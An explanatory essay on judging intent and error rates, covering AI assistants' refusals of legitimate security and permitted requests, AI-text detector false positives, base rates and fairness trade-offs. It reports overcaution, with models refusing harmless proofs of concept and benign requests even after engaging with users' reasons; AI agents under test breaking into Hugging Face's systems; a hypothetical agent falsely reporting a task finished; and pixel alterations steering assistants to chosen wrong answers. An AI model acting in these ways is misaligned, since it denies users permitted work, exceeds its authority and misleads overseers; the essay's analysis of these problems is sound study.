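The odds that the user is an attacker rise from 1:9 to 4:9 because attackers make the claim four times as often as defenders. If defenders made it more often, the same words would reduce suspicion. Evidence that attackers cannot easily copy, such as a verified employer, would work better because defenders would be more likely to provide it.

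Nobody has published the real proportions of true and false claims, so it is unclear whether assistants are right to be wary. Even if they are right on average, they can be badly wrong about a particular group. Every student in the contest had permission, so if the models had learned to be suspicious from other people's false claims, that suspicion was misplaced here.

Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. Models may have learned from attackers who falsely claimed to be security researchers, as in the example above. The statement may instead draw attention to the sensitivity of the request. Everyday tasks such as cooking don't require permission, so a user who mentions permission hints that the task might.

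The researchers' evidence that mentioning authorisation itself causes refusals is suggestive but weak. They removed the mention from refused requests, kept the technical content, and submitted them again. The refusal rate for requests that had mentioned authorisation fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and if they resubmitted only the refused requests, the rate could not have gone up. They do not report resubmitting the original wording, which would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

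The study's most striking finding is that models refused 50% of requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, compared with 28.7% of those with attack vocabulary alone. The evidence for this is even weaker, because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both.

A model can also recognise a good reason and still refuse. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. Their replies engaged with the case against the rule 57.5% of the time, which means many refusals included a discussion of the user's reason.

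### Newer security models

The models in the contest study date from 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that leading AI models then refused to help with critical parts of the defence, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it could run itself.

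Their own study tested ten models on 430 known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the researchers asked a model to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that uses the flaw in an attack. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring someone to a working attack. The researchers classed explanations and lower-risk proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

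Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the seven, explained almost every flaw but refused every proof of concept, however harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused every proof of concept, and the published figures imply that it refused about half of the requests for an explanation. All five models refused safer and riskier proofs of concept alike. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse, refusing more of the lower-risk ones (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

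Whether a proof of concept is safe or risky is partly a matter of opinion, and any two of the experts agreed 82% of the time. The ratings cover what an answer would make possible but not who is asking, so the study measures how well models judge requests rather than the people making them.

The researchers tested the effect of stated context on five of the models, using 50 of the vulnerabilities. Before each request, they put one of four statements in which the user claimed to be a student, a member of a company's security team, a hired security tester or someone running a benchmark. Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of the safe requests without a statement and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one, depending on the statement. Three other models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, refused fewer of the risky requests when given a statement.

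Stating a purpose therefore does not backfire in every model. The evidence for Opus 5.5 is also thin, because each test ran once and included only 73 safe requests. The model answered 39 of them when no purpose was stated and between 27 and 37 when one was, so the smallest difference was two requests. In the full study, nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals came from the provider's filter, so the statements may have affected a classifier more than the model's own judgment of the user.

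### Studying or copying

Inferring intent from conversations is difficult in education too. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools, containing 12,650 messages. One of its measures, assignment dependency, was meant to show whether a student was using the tool to do set homework.

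Language models rated each whole conversation on four signs. Text that looked copied from an assignment counted for 40% of the score, jumping between unrelated problems for 30%, seeking answers without trying to understand them for 20%, and signs of a deadline for 10%. For comparison, an assistant professor and a graduate student who co-wrote the study also rated conversations. One rated 248 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other independently rated 100 of the same conversations.

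The models' ratings averaged 3.00 and the humans' averaged 1.49. Only 55% of the models' ratings came within one point of the human rating. The humans gave 81% of the conversations the lowest possible rating, which means no dependency on assignments.

The largest disagreement was over a medical sciences course, where the tool quizzed students on past exam questions. According to the study, automated methods flagged 72% of these conversations as assignment-related, while the humans flagged only 7%. The 72% may not be a share of conversations, since the study's results table lists 72 as the course's average score out of 100. Either way, the automated ratings were far higher than the humans thought justified.

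The likely reason is that practice and copying can look the same. A student revising with old exam papers will produce numbered questions and words like "calculate", and so will a student pasting in tonight's homework. Anyone who knew the tool was a quiz would expect questions and words like these. The model's instructions, which the study prints in full, list the four signs but not the tool's purpose.

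A much simpler program, which only searched for features such as question numbers and the word "homework", gave exactly the same rating as the humans 82% of the time. This was only slightly better than giving every conversation the lowest rating, which would have matched the humans 81% of the time.

The human ratings do not prove what the students were doing. The raters saw only the conversations, and because they had designed the measures, they may have shared assumptions that other teachers would reject. Finding real homework in a conversation would not show cheating either, because instructors in one of the courses encouraged students to use an AI assistant for all their coursework.

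### Can anything beyond the wording reveal intent?

If an attacker and a defender send identical text, a classifier that sees only the text must give both the same score. If the two users deserve different treatment, the classifier will be wrong about one of them. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) makes this point and adds that nobody has established how much the user's history would help.

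Despite this argument, wording is still useful evidence of intent, because most attackers and defenders send different requests. A user who says he wants a knife to kill his sister has revealed a good deal about his intent. But models also react to wording that reveals nothing. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, and one of them, Llama-3-8B, refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. Models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to answer fewer harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03). Most of these models are small and fairly old, but the result is evidence against the idea that wrongful refusals are an unavoidable result of making models safe.

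Context could help an assistant distinguish between users who write the same thing but intend different things. An assistant working as an agent inside a company's systems can examine the code it has to test and the names of the servers involved, which are often better evidence than a user's claim to have permission. So far, agents seem to make little use of such evidence. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested agents in settings, such as hospitals and power grids, where it says they should always refuse to help with an attack. Whether they refused depended almost entirely on the user's request, not the setting.

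The evidence on history is limited. Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra keep its earlier work on a vulnerability when they made the next request about it. The model answered the same share of safe requests as it did without that work, and refused slightly fewer risky ones. But that history covered only a few steps of one task and included nothing about the user's past behaviour.

More text does not always improve a judgement, either. Kobler and colleagues also had GPT-5 assess whether students were exploring ideas or just seeking answers. It agreed exactly with the human raters 72% of the time when it judged one exchange at a time, but only 19% when it judged the whole conversation. Conversation history can also harm an innocent user if an early misjudgement makes the assistant suspicious of everything that follows. Account-level checks extend this risk to later conversations.

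A clarifying question is most useful when the assistant does not know what the user wants. Somebody who asks how malware survives a restart may be trying to remove it or to understand it. If the user says they want to remove it, the assistant can explain how, and that explanation is of little use to an attacker even if the user is lying. Asking about identity or permission is much less useful, because anyone can claim either.

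Some tests of refusal give an assistant no credit when it asks for clarification. Jordan, for example, counts such a reply as a failure to comply. Training an assistant to do well on such a test would discourage it from asking. Jordan does not measure whether asking helps an assistant tell honest users from dishonest ones.

Sometimes the assistant also has nobody to ask. Campbell and colleagues describe a security agent that works alone during an attack and needs a language model's help to analyse malware. If the model refused, a human defender could explain the task or do it by hand, but the agent might fail at that step, report that it had finished, and leave the system exposed.

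## Base rates, thresholds and the share of flags that are wrong

The share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate as well as the detector's error rates. Base rates differ, so the same detector can be right about nearly everyone it flags at one college and wrong about most of those it flags at another.

### From error rates to the meaning of a flag

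Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these numbers combine. Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Out of all cases, a share b × d are guilty and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f are innocent and flagged. So

positive predictive value = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Schnell works this out for an imaginary detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. The table uses his figures for base rates of 1% and 50%, and adds a case in between.

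| AI-written essays in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The detector flags 5% of honest essays in every row, so an honest student is equally likely to be flagged however common cheating is. A teacher can conclude more from a flag where cheating is more common.

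Base rates also affect detectors that report a percentage. Schnell points out that even a properly calibrated probability holds only for the mix of texts used to calibrate it. Suppose a company calibrated its detector on equal numbers of human and AI essays. A score of 98% then means that AI essays get that score 49 times as often as human ones (98 ÷ 2). In a class where AI wrote 5% of the essays, the score raises the odds of AI authorship from 1:19 to 49:19, a probability of 72%. In a class where AI wrote 1%, the probability is 33%.

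Davalos and Yin (2024), in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, tested the commercial detectors GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 application essays that Texas A&M University received in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The detectors flagged 1% to 2% of them, sometimes with almost 100% certainty. The base rate of AI-written essays was practically zero, so all of those flags were wrong.

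### Estimating the share without the base rate

A school seldom knows how many of its students cheat, but it can count how many essays its detector flags. That is enough for a rough limit. False flags would make up a share f of all essays if every student were honest, and less otherwise. Therefore

share of flags that are wrong ≤ false positive rate ÷ share of all essays flagged

Davalos and Yin also ran the detectors on 305 essays from the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the detectors flagged about 9% of them (about 27 essays). If the false positive rate was still 1% to 2%, no more than 11% to 22% of those flags were wrong. Both samples are small, so the true limit could be well outside that range.

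Where AI use is very common, the upper limit on the share of flags that are wrong is much lower. GPTZero flagged 56% of the 2025 applicants studied by Isley and colleagues, and the same setting had flagged at most 1.4% of applicants in any year before ChatGPT. If that error rate still held, at most 2.5% of the flagged applicants were innocent.

The calculation is only as accurate as its false positive rate, and a rate measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set an open Pangram model's threshold to flag 1% of human-written test passages, then ran the model on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Suppose AI wrote 10% of a set of pages and the model catches 72% of those, as it did on one benchmark.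 At a false positive rate of 1%, 89% of its flags would be right. At 4.5%, 64% would be right, and at 28.5%, 22% would be.

Web pages have menus and templates that essays lack, so these rates do not apply to schools. But a school that relies on an error rate from a vendor's test takes a similar risk. Choosing the wrong product is an even greater risk. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) found false positive rates from 0% to 100% among 13 detectors.

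### When almost everyone is innocent

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 users of an AI assistant is malicious, and that a safety classifier flags 99% of malicious users and 0.1% of the others. Among 10 million users, 100 are malicious, and the classifier flags 99 of them along with about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in 100 is correct, even though this classifier makes far fewer errors than Schnell's essay detector.

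Catching every malicious user would hardly change that figure. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one innocent user in 100,000. In general, when misconduct is rare, most flags are wrong unless the false positive rate is lower than the base rate.

A company can also raise the base rate by screening a narrower group. Malicious users are presumably more common among people who ask for working ransomware than among users as a whole, so a flag on such a request is more likely to be correct. A teacher who checks only essays that already look odd also starts from a higher base rate, if her suspicions are better than chance.

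A system with a false positive rate of 0.1% per request can flag far more innocent people than one with a rate of 0.1% per user. If an innocent person sends 1,000 requests in a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%.

### One student, forty essays

If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and a student hands in 40 honest essays, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.99^40, or 67%. The student therefore has a 33% chance of getting at least one false flag.

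This assumes that the errors are independent, so a false flag on one essay doesn't change the chance of a false flag on the student's next. If some students write in a way that regularly sets off the detector, the same number of false flags falls on fewer people. The table compares the two situations for 1,000 honest students with 40 essays each. In the right-hand column, the detector flags half of the essays by 20 students and none by anyone else.

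| | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on 20 students |
|---|---|---|
| Average false positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| False flags in total | 400 | 400 |
| Students flagged at least once | 331 | 20 |
| Students flagged at least twice | 61 | 20 |
| Students flagged at least five times | 0 | 20 |

A vendor that published only the average would report 1% in both cases. But a rule that punished students after five flags would almost never punish an honest student in the first case, and would punish all 20 of the unlucky ones in the second.

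There is some evidence on which column is closer to the truth. GPTZero's loosest setting flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays that Isley and colleagues studied, and at least one essay from 6.4% of the applicants. Each applicant wrote five essays, so independent errors would have affected 6.8% of applicants, which means the errors clustered very little. But the essays were short and on different topics, and a student who writes the same kind of assignment every week may well be flagged more consistently.

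Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if some students write much as AI does, some clustering of false flags on those students is unavoidable. A detector's flag rate on AI text can exceed its flag rate on a student's honest writing by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. If that distance is 0.05, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must also flag at least 75% of the student's honest essays.

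Garland supposes that 10% of students write this much like AI. The average false positive rate is then at least 7.5%, even if the detector never flags anyone else. If the university instead capped the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays. Better software could not avoid this trade-off.

These numbers are illustrative. The low error rates of the best current detectors suggest that student and AI writing actually overlap much less. If a detector catches 80% of AI essays and flags only 0.3% of honest ones, Garland's inequality implies that at most 0.4% of students can write that much like AI. The detector would still flag three out of four honest essays by those few students, which the 0.3% average would not show.

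### What a second flag adds

Moira Olmsted was taking online courses at Central Methodist University in 2023 when she received a zero for one of her three weekly reading summaries. According to Davalos and Yin, her teacher said a detector had flagged the work as likely AI-generated, and that her writing had been flagged at least once before. Olmsted replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way. She got the grade changed, but was warned that the teacher would treat another flag like plagiarism.

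How much the earlier flag should have counted depends on why it happened. Schnell's detector flags AI essays at 19 times the rate of human ones (95% ÷ 5%). With a base rate of 1%, and if students who cheat always use AI, one flag raises the odds of cheating from 1:99 to 19:99, or a probability of 16%. If the detector's errors are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds by 19 again, and the probability rises to 78%.

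Now suppose the detector flags 80% of later essays by an honest student it has already flagged, because the style is the same. A second flag then multiplies the odds by only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and the probability that the student used AI rises from 16% to 19%. If Olmsted's style caused the earlier flags, the next one was likely whether or not she used AI, and the teacher's warning made her punishment depend on that flag.

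Any system that counts flags has this difficulty, including one that an AI company uses to limit accounts after repeated warnings. To know how much evidence a second flag adds, the company would have to measure how often innocent users who have been flagged once are flagged again. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false flags clustered within websites, probably because the detector was reacting to page templates. Counting flags per site would have made some sites look like persistent users of AI when they had only reused a template.

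If a reviewer checks the first flag and finds an innocent cause that is likely to recur, later flags of the same kind should count for less.

### Asking another detector

Ken Sahib, a multilingual student at Berkeley College in New York, also received a zero for a summary. His teacher wrote, "Every tool I tried produced the same result." Such agreement means little if the tools make the same mistakes.

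The web study found that false flags from the open Pangram model (a trained classifier) and Binoculars (which relies on perplexity) were independent. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. That is 0.3% of the pages, while the Pangram model flagged around a tenth of them. On pages like these, a flag from both detectors is much stronger evidence than a flag from one.

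Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues that tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by people writing in a second language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Eighteen essays were wrongly flagged by all seven, compared with about three at most if the detectors' errors had been independent. Several early detectors relied on how predictable the text was, so one plainly written essay could mislead them all, and a teacher who tried each in turn would have seen the same mistake repeated.

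Two products from one company may also miss the same AI texts. The web study left Pangram's commercial detector out of its main estimate because it tended to miss the same ones as the company's open model. However, the two did not share false flags. In a sample of 20,100 old pages, the open model flagged 1,593 and the commercial detector flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593. A school using two detectors therefore needs to check separately whether they miss the same AI texts and whether they wrongly flag the same human ones.

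### Choosing a threshold by its costs

How likely must guilt be before it makes sense to act? Let p be the probability that the person is guilty, F the harm of acting against someone innocent, and M the harm of failing to act against someone guilty. Acting causes an average harm of (1 − p) × F, and not acting causes p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

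p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a college considers it nine times as bad to fail an honest student as to miss a cheat, it should act only when the probability that the student cheated is above 90%. A single flag from Schnell's detector would meet that threshold at a base rate of 50%, but not at 1% or 10%.

The rule applies to each case's probability, while the positive predictive value is an average over all flagged cases. A case that barely crosses the threshold usually has a probability below that average.

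For an assistant, missing a malicious user can be worse than refusing an innocent one. In the example of 10 million users, the company wrongly refuses about 100 innocent people for every malicious one it stops. That is worthwhile if stopping one malicious user prevents more harm than 100 wrongful refusals cause, as is clearly the case for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic. If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for refusing falls to about one in a million, the same figure Anthropic uses in its rule for the most dangerous requests.

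Even when the company is justified in refusing a request, it may not be justified in punishing the user. A refusal wastes some of an innocent user's time, but if the company closes their account they may lose their work, and a report to the police could do far more damage. The refusal has also already prevented much of the harm, so further steps can prevent less. The next table shows how the threshold changes, using invented values for harm in which one unit is the harm of a single wrongful refusal.

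| Action | Harm to an innocent user | Further harm prevented if the user is guilty | Act if guilt is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the answer | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Also close the account | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Also report the user to the police | 100,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

A flag that is right 1% of the time justifies only the refusal.

Many people would also call it unjust to use the formula for punishment, whatever the value of M. If M is large enough, the formula supports punishing 99 innocent people to stop one attacker, but punishment is supposed to be for something the person did. Disciplinary bodies usually set a minimum standard of proof instead, like the clear and convincing evidence that the California bar required.

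Even for refusals, M and F are easy to misjudge. M should include only the harm that a refusal prevents, which is small if an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. F should include the damage an attack does while a defender waits for help. The company that sets the threshold bears little of the harm to a wrongly refused user, so it has a reason to underestimate that harm. And if errors cluster, the same people are wrongly refused repeatedly, and the tenth refusal may be much worse for them than the first.

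A simpler policy is to fix a maximum false positive rate and catch as many guilty people as that allows. This limits the average risk to innocent people without requiring an estimate of M. But it doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong. In the assistant example, 99% of the flags were false even with a maximum false positive rate of 0.1%.

### A test that reports its own odds

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) reports the probability that a student flagged by its homework test copied from an AI assistant, and how much that probability depends on the paper's assumptions. Vendors usually publish error rates and leave schools to work out this probability themselves.

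The test uses multiple-choice questions with pictures. For each question the researchers picked a wrong answer at random, then slightly altered the picture's pixels to steer AI assistants towards it. People shown the original and altered pictures mostly judged that the content relevant to the question was the same. A student who copies an assistant's answers throughout the assignment will therefore give an unusual set of wrong answers that an honest student is unlikely to match.

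The alteration usually failed. It produced the chosen wrong answer about 8% of the time on average in the most favourable of three question sets, and about 2% in the least favourable. The researchers asked the assistants each promising question 30 times and kept the questions where the effect was reliable. From these they built a 20-question assignment designed to work against Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

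The test uses the same odds calculation as before. Let p be the probability that the assistant gives the chosen wrong answer, and q the probability that an honest student does. Each time the student gives that answer, the test multiplies the odds of copying by p ÷ q, and each time they don't, by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, a match multiplies the odds by nine and a non-match divides them by nine. The test combines these ratios over the assignment and flags the student if the result passes a threshold. For each assistant, the researchers chose the strictest threshold that would still catch 95% of students who copied from it throughout.

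To set the values of q, five researchers with teaching experience estimated how students would answer, and the team used the highest estimate for each question to be cautious. With these values, the test flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. The table shows how likely a flagged student is to have copied, for two assumed base rates.

| Assistant and assumption | Honest students flagged | Flag is right, if 1% copy | Flag is right, if 5% copy |
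|---|---|---|---|
| Three intended assistants, researchers' estimates of q | under 0.08% | at least 93% | at least 98.6% |
| Three intended assistants, q set to 0.5 | about 2% | about 32% | about 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, researchers' estimates | 0.12% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4, researchers' estimates | 26% | 3.5% | 16% |

Setting q to 0.5 is deliberately pessimistic, because 0.5 is the highest value possible if honest students give the correct answer at least as often as the chosen wrong one. The test still catches 95% of copiers, but if only 1% of students copy, about two-thirds of its flags could be wrong. Confidence in a flag therefore depends largely on the five researchers' judgement of how students behave, which the study did not check against real students' answers.

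The researchers did not design the assignment for Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4, but it worked almost as well against Gemini 3 Flash as against the assistants they designed it for. For GPT-5.4, a test that caught 95% of copiers would also flag about a quarter of honest students. A teacher could avoid that by keeping the stricter thresholds set for the other assistants, but would then probably miss many students who used GPT-5.4.

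The calculation also assumes that an honest student's answers to different questions are independent, apart from the estimated difficulty of each question. Braun and colleagues defend this by saying that they chose the wrong answers at random, so a weak or tired student would have no particular tendency to pick them. But they accept that students might share a misconception that leads to several of the chosen answers, and that estimates for single questions cannot rule this out. If one more honest student in every 100 passed the threshold because of a shared misconception, the probability that a flag is right would fall from 93% to 47% at a base rate of 1%. Braun and colleagues recommend treating a match as a reason to review the student's work and consider other explanations, not as proof.

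## Why errors fall more heavily on some people

People who are falsely flagged more often than others may share a trait, such as a first language or a disability. People writing in a second language are the best-known example, largely because of an experiment from early 2023.

### Second-language writers in 2023

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by second-language writers and 88 by American eighth-graders. The second-language essays came from a Chinese educational forum and were written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of the eighth-graders' essays. Only two of the TOEFL essays got past all seven detectors.

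The proposed explanation is that people with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which makes their essays more predictable and so lowers their perplexity. The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest.

To test the idea, the researchers used ChatGPT to replace the word choices in the TOEFL essays with those of a native speaker. The average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. They also used it to simplify the American essays, and the rate rose from 5% to 57%. This second result is weaker evidence, because the simplified essays contained some real AI text for the detectors to find. The rewritten TOEFL essays also contained AI text, yet the detectors flagged fewer of them, which makes the first result stronger.

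Skilled non-native writers may show the same pattern. The researchers also examined 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference with a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even when the papers had similar review scores. The researchers did not report how many of these abstracts a detector would have flagged.

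Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study with small samples, and most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. One set of essays came from people preparing for or taking an admissions test and the other from 13- and 14-year-olds at school, so some of the gap may come from age or the task rather than language. Turnitin responded that its own detector showed a significant difference only on texts below its 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*.

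### What later tests found

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested Plagramme, a current commercial detector, on the same two sets of essays. Plagramme flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is much lower than the 2023 average, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, no longer explains the gap, because it had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores. The improvement since 2023 may be partly illusory, because Liang and colleagues published their data online and a company could have trained its detector on these essays.

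The study mainly concerned Czech. The researchers compared 450 essays by people learning Czech with 450 by native schoolchildren, and found the learners' essays *less* predictable. Their figures correspond to a typical perplexity of about 32 for the learners and 24 for the native children. In the English sets, the TOEFL essays were more predictable, at about 12, compared with about 20 for the American ones.

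Learners' small vocabulary lowers the perplexity of their writing by making it easier to predict, but their mistakes in grammar and spelling raise it. In the Czech essays the mistakes had the larger effect, probably because Czech has many word endings to get wrong. In samples of 100 essays from each group, Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' work and 1% of the native-speaking children's.

One detector that the researchers trained themselves looked badly biased against the learners because of a difference in file formatting. It flagged 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the native children's. The researchers traced the gap to the non-breaking space, an invisible character that occurred only in the native children's files. When they replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector flagged 58% of the native children's essays, a higher share than for the learners. Anyone who measures bias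 by comparing two collections of essays has to rule out accidental differences like this one.

Isley and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on current products. They found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants, or among applicants who had taken an English test, but they did not publish the rates for each group. Their overall figures imply that GPTZero's strictest setting flagged only about 30 of some 3,900 people who applied before ChatGPT was released. With so few errors to compare, they could have missed even a twofold difference between groups, but not a gap as wide as the one from 2023.

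The choice of detector matters a great deal. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022.

| How the detector works | Detectors tested | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how predictable each word is | 4 | 99.8–100% |
| Makes more elaborate comparisons of word probabilities | 6 | 0.0–25.2% |
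| Classifier trained on labelled examples | 3 | 16.7–93.1% |

These rates alone do not measure bias, because the study had no manuscripts by native speakers. The detectors might flag native speakers' writing just as often. But the study also included a second version of each manuscript, corrected by a native-speaking editor. If non-native phrasing caused the flags, the corrections should have removed many of them. The false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with MAGE, a classifier, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT, which compares probabilities. Non-native English evidently does not affect all detectors in the same way.

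The charge of bias against second-language writers is therefore accurate for the early detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, particularly those that rely on predictability. It may also be accurate for some commercial products on some kinds of text, as Plagramme's results on the TOEFL essays suggest. Results on the admissions essays don't support extending it to the current versions of GPTZero or Pangram. Students whose teachers use free tools of the older kind may still face this bias.

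### More flags without more errors

Detectors may also flag second-language writers more often because more of them use AI to correct their English. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a comparison of letters to a dermatology journal by American authors and by authors from three Asian countries. Detectors were more likely to flag the Asian authors' letters from 2024 than those from 2020. After an AI model polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the authors' language background.

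Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that an American address is a poor guide to an author's first language, since many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. That weakens the comparison between the two groups of authors but not the finding about polishing, because the detectors responded to AI wording in everyone's letters. A school that punishes everyone the detectors flag will still punish second-language writers more often if they rely more on AI editing. Whether that is unfair depends on the school's rules about editing.

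### Could a better detector remove the problem?

Garland argues that some false accusations would remain however good the software became. His example of a detector that wrongly flags at least 7.5% of honest essays comes from a general inequality:

average false positive rate ≥ overlap share × (detection rate − distance)

The distance is the total variation distance between a student's writing and AI writing, and the overlap share is the proportion of students who are within that distance. Total variation distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event, such as the detector flagging a text. For each student within the distance, the detector's flag rate on honest work is therefore at least its detection rate minus the distance. Multiplying that minimum by the overlap share gives the lowest possible average flag rate on honest work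 across all students, which in Garland's example is 0.10 × 0.75.

Nobody has measured either the overlap share or the distance. Garland thinks an overlap share of 5% to 20% is plausible at a diverse university. He notes that international students make up 20% to 33% of enrolments at such places, and he takes the 61.3% figure from 2023 to mean that many second-language writers produce text much like AI's. This last inference is weak because, although seven early detectors failed to tell the TOEFL essays from AI text, a better detector might distinguish them.

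The inequality also works in reverse, so measured error rates can set a minimum for the distance. Garland gives a version for groups, in which the distance lies between AI writing and the pooled writing of everyone in the group:

distance ≥ detection rate − the group's false positive rate

If a detector catches 90% of AI essays and flags 1% of a group's honest ones, the distance between AI essays and that group's honest essays is at least 0.89. The low error rates of the best commercial detectors are therefore evidence against a large overlap, at least for the kinds of writing in those tests. A few individuals may still write much more like AI than the rest of their group. The result also applies only to the kind of AI text tested. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author, the detectors caught fewer of the passages, so the provable minimum distance is smaller.

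The distance between a student's writing and an AI's also depends on the assignment. Garland expects more overlap when students summarise a set article in 500 words than when they relate a theory to their own experience, because a summary leaves both the student and the AI less freedom. Moira Olmsted's and Ken Sahib's disputed assignments were both summaries. Garland's result holds only when the detector is given a single finished text. Drafts, earlier work or a conversation with the student can distinguish cases that look the same from that text alone.

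Garland recommends that universities measure the errors directly. They would collect essays that students are known to have written themselves, sort them by first language, degree programme and type of assignment, and run the detector on each set. He would then have them set a separate threshold for each group of students and type of task. But a university that did this would have to decide what the thresholds should make equal across the groups.

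### Two kinds of equality that conflict

A detector could treat two groups equally by giving honest members of both the same chance of being flagged, or by making flags equally likely to be correct for both. If cheating is more common in one group, an imperfect detector that catches the same share of cheats in each group cannot meet both standards.

This problem became well known through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which makes the program, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be expected when the two groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in the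 data from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

Her equation is a rearrangement of the formula for positive predictive value. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate as before, and PPV for the positive predictive value,

f = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × d

If PPV and d are the same in two groups, f must be higher in the group with the higher base rate.

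In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one admissions essay from 69.3% of the international applicants and 38.6% of the domestic ones. Suppose, for example, that these were the true shares who used AI, and that a less accurate detector catches 80% of AI users and is right about 90% of the people it flags in each group. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | International | Domestic |
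|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 693 | 386 |
| Did not use AI | 307 | 614 |
| Users flagged (80%) | 554 | 309 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 62 | 34 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20.1% | 5.6% |

Honest international applicants are more than three times as likely as other honest applicants to be flagged, even though 90% of flags are correct in both groups. The international group has more true flags, so at the same rate it also has more false ones, and these are spread over fewer honest people.

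The university could instead require a false positive rate of 5.6% in both groups. Then 97% of the flags on international applicants would be right, compared with 90% of those on domestic applicants. The university would probably have to use different thresholds for the two groups, so two applicants could submit the same essay and get different results because of their nationality.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for detectors that report a probability. It sets three conditions. The first is that the probabilities are accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group who score 30% are guilty. The second is that the average score for innocent people is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average for guilty people is also the same in both groups.

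The reason these conflict takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of guilty people. If the probabilities are accurate, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

b = b × y + (1 − b) × x

which rearranges to

b × (1 − y) = (1 − b) × x

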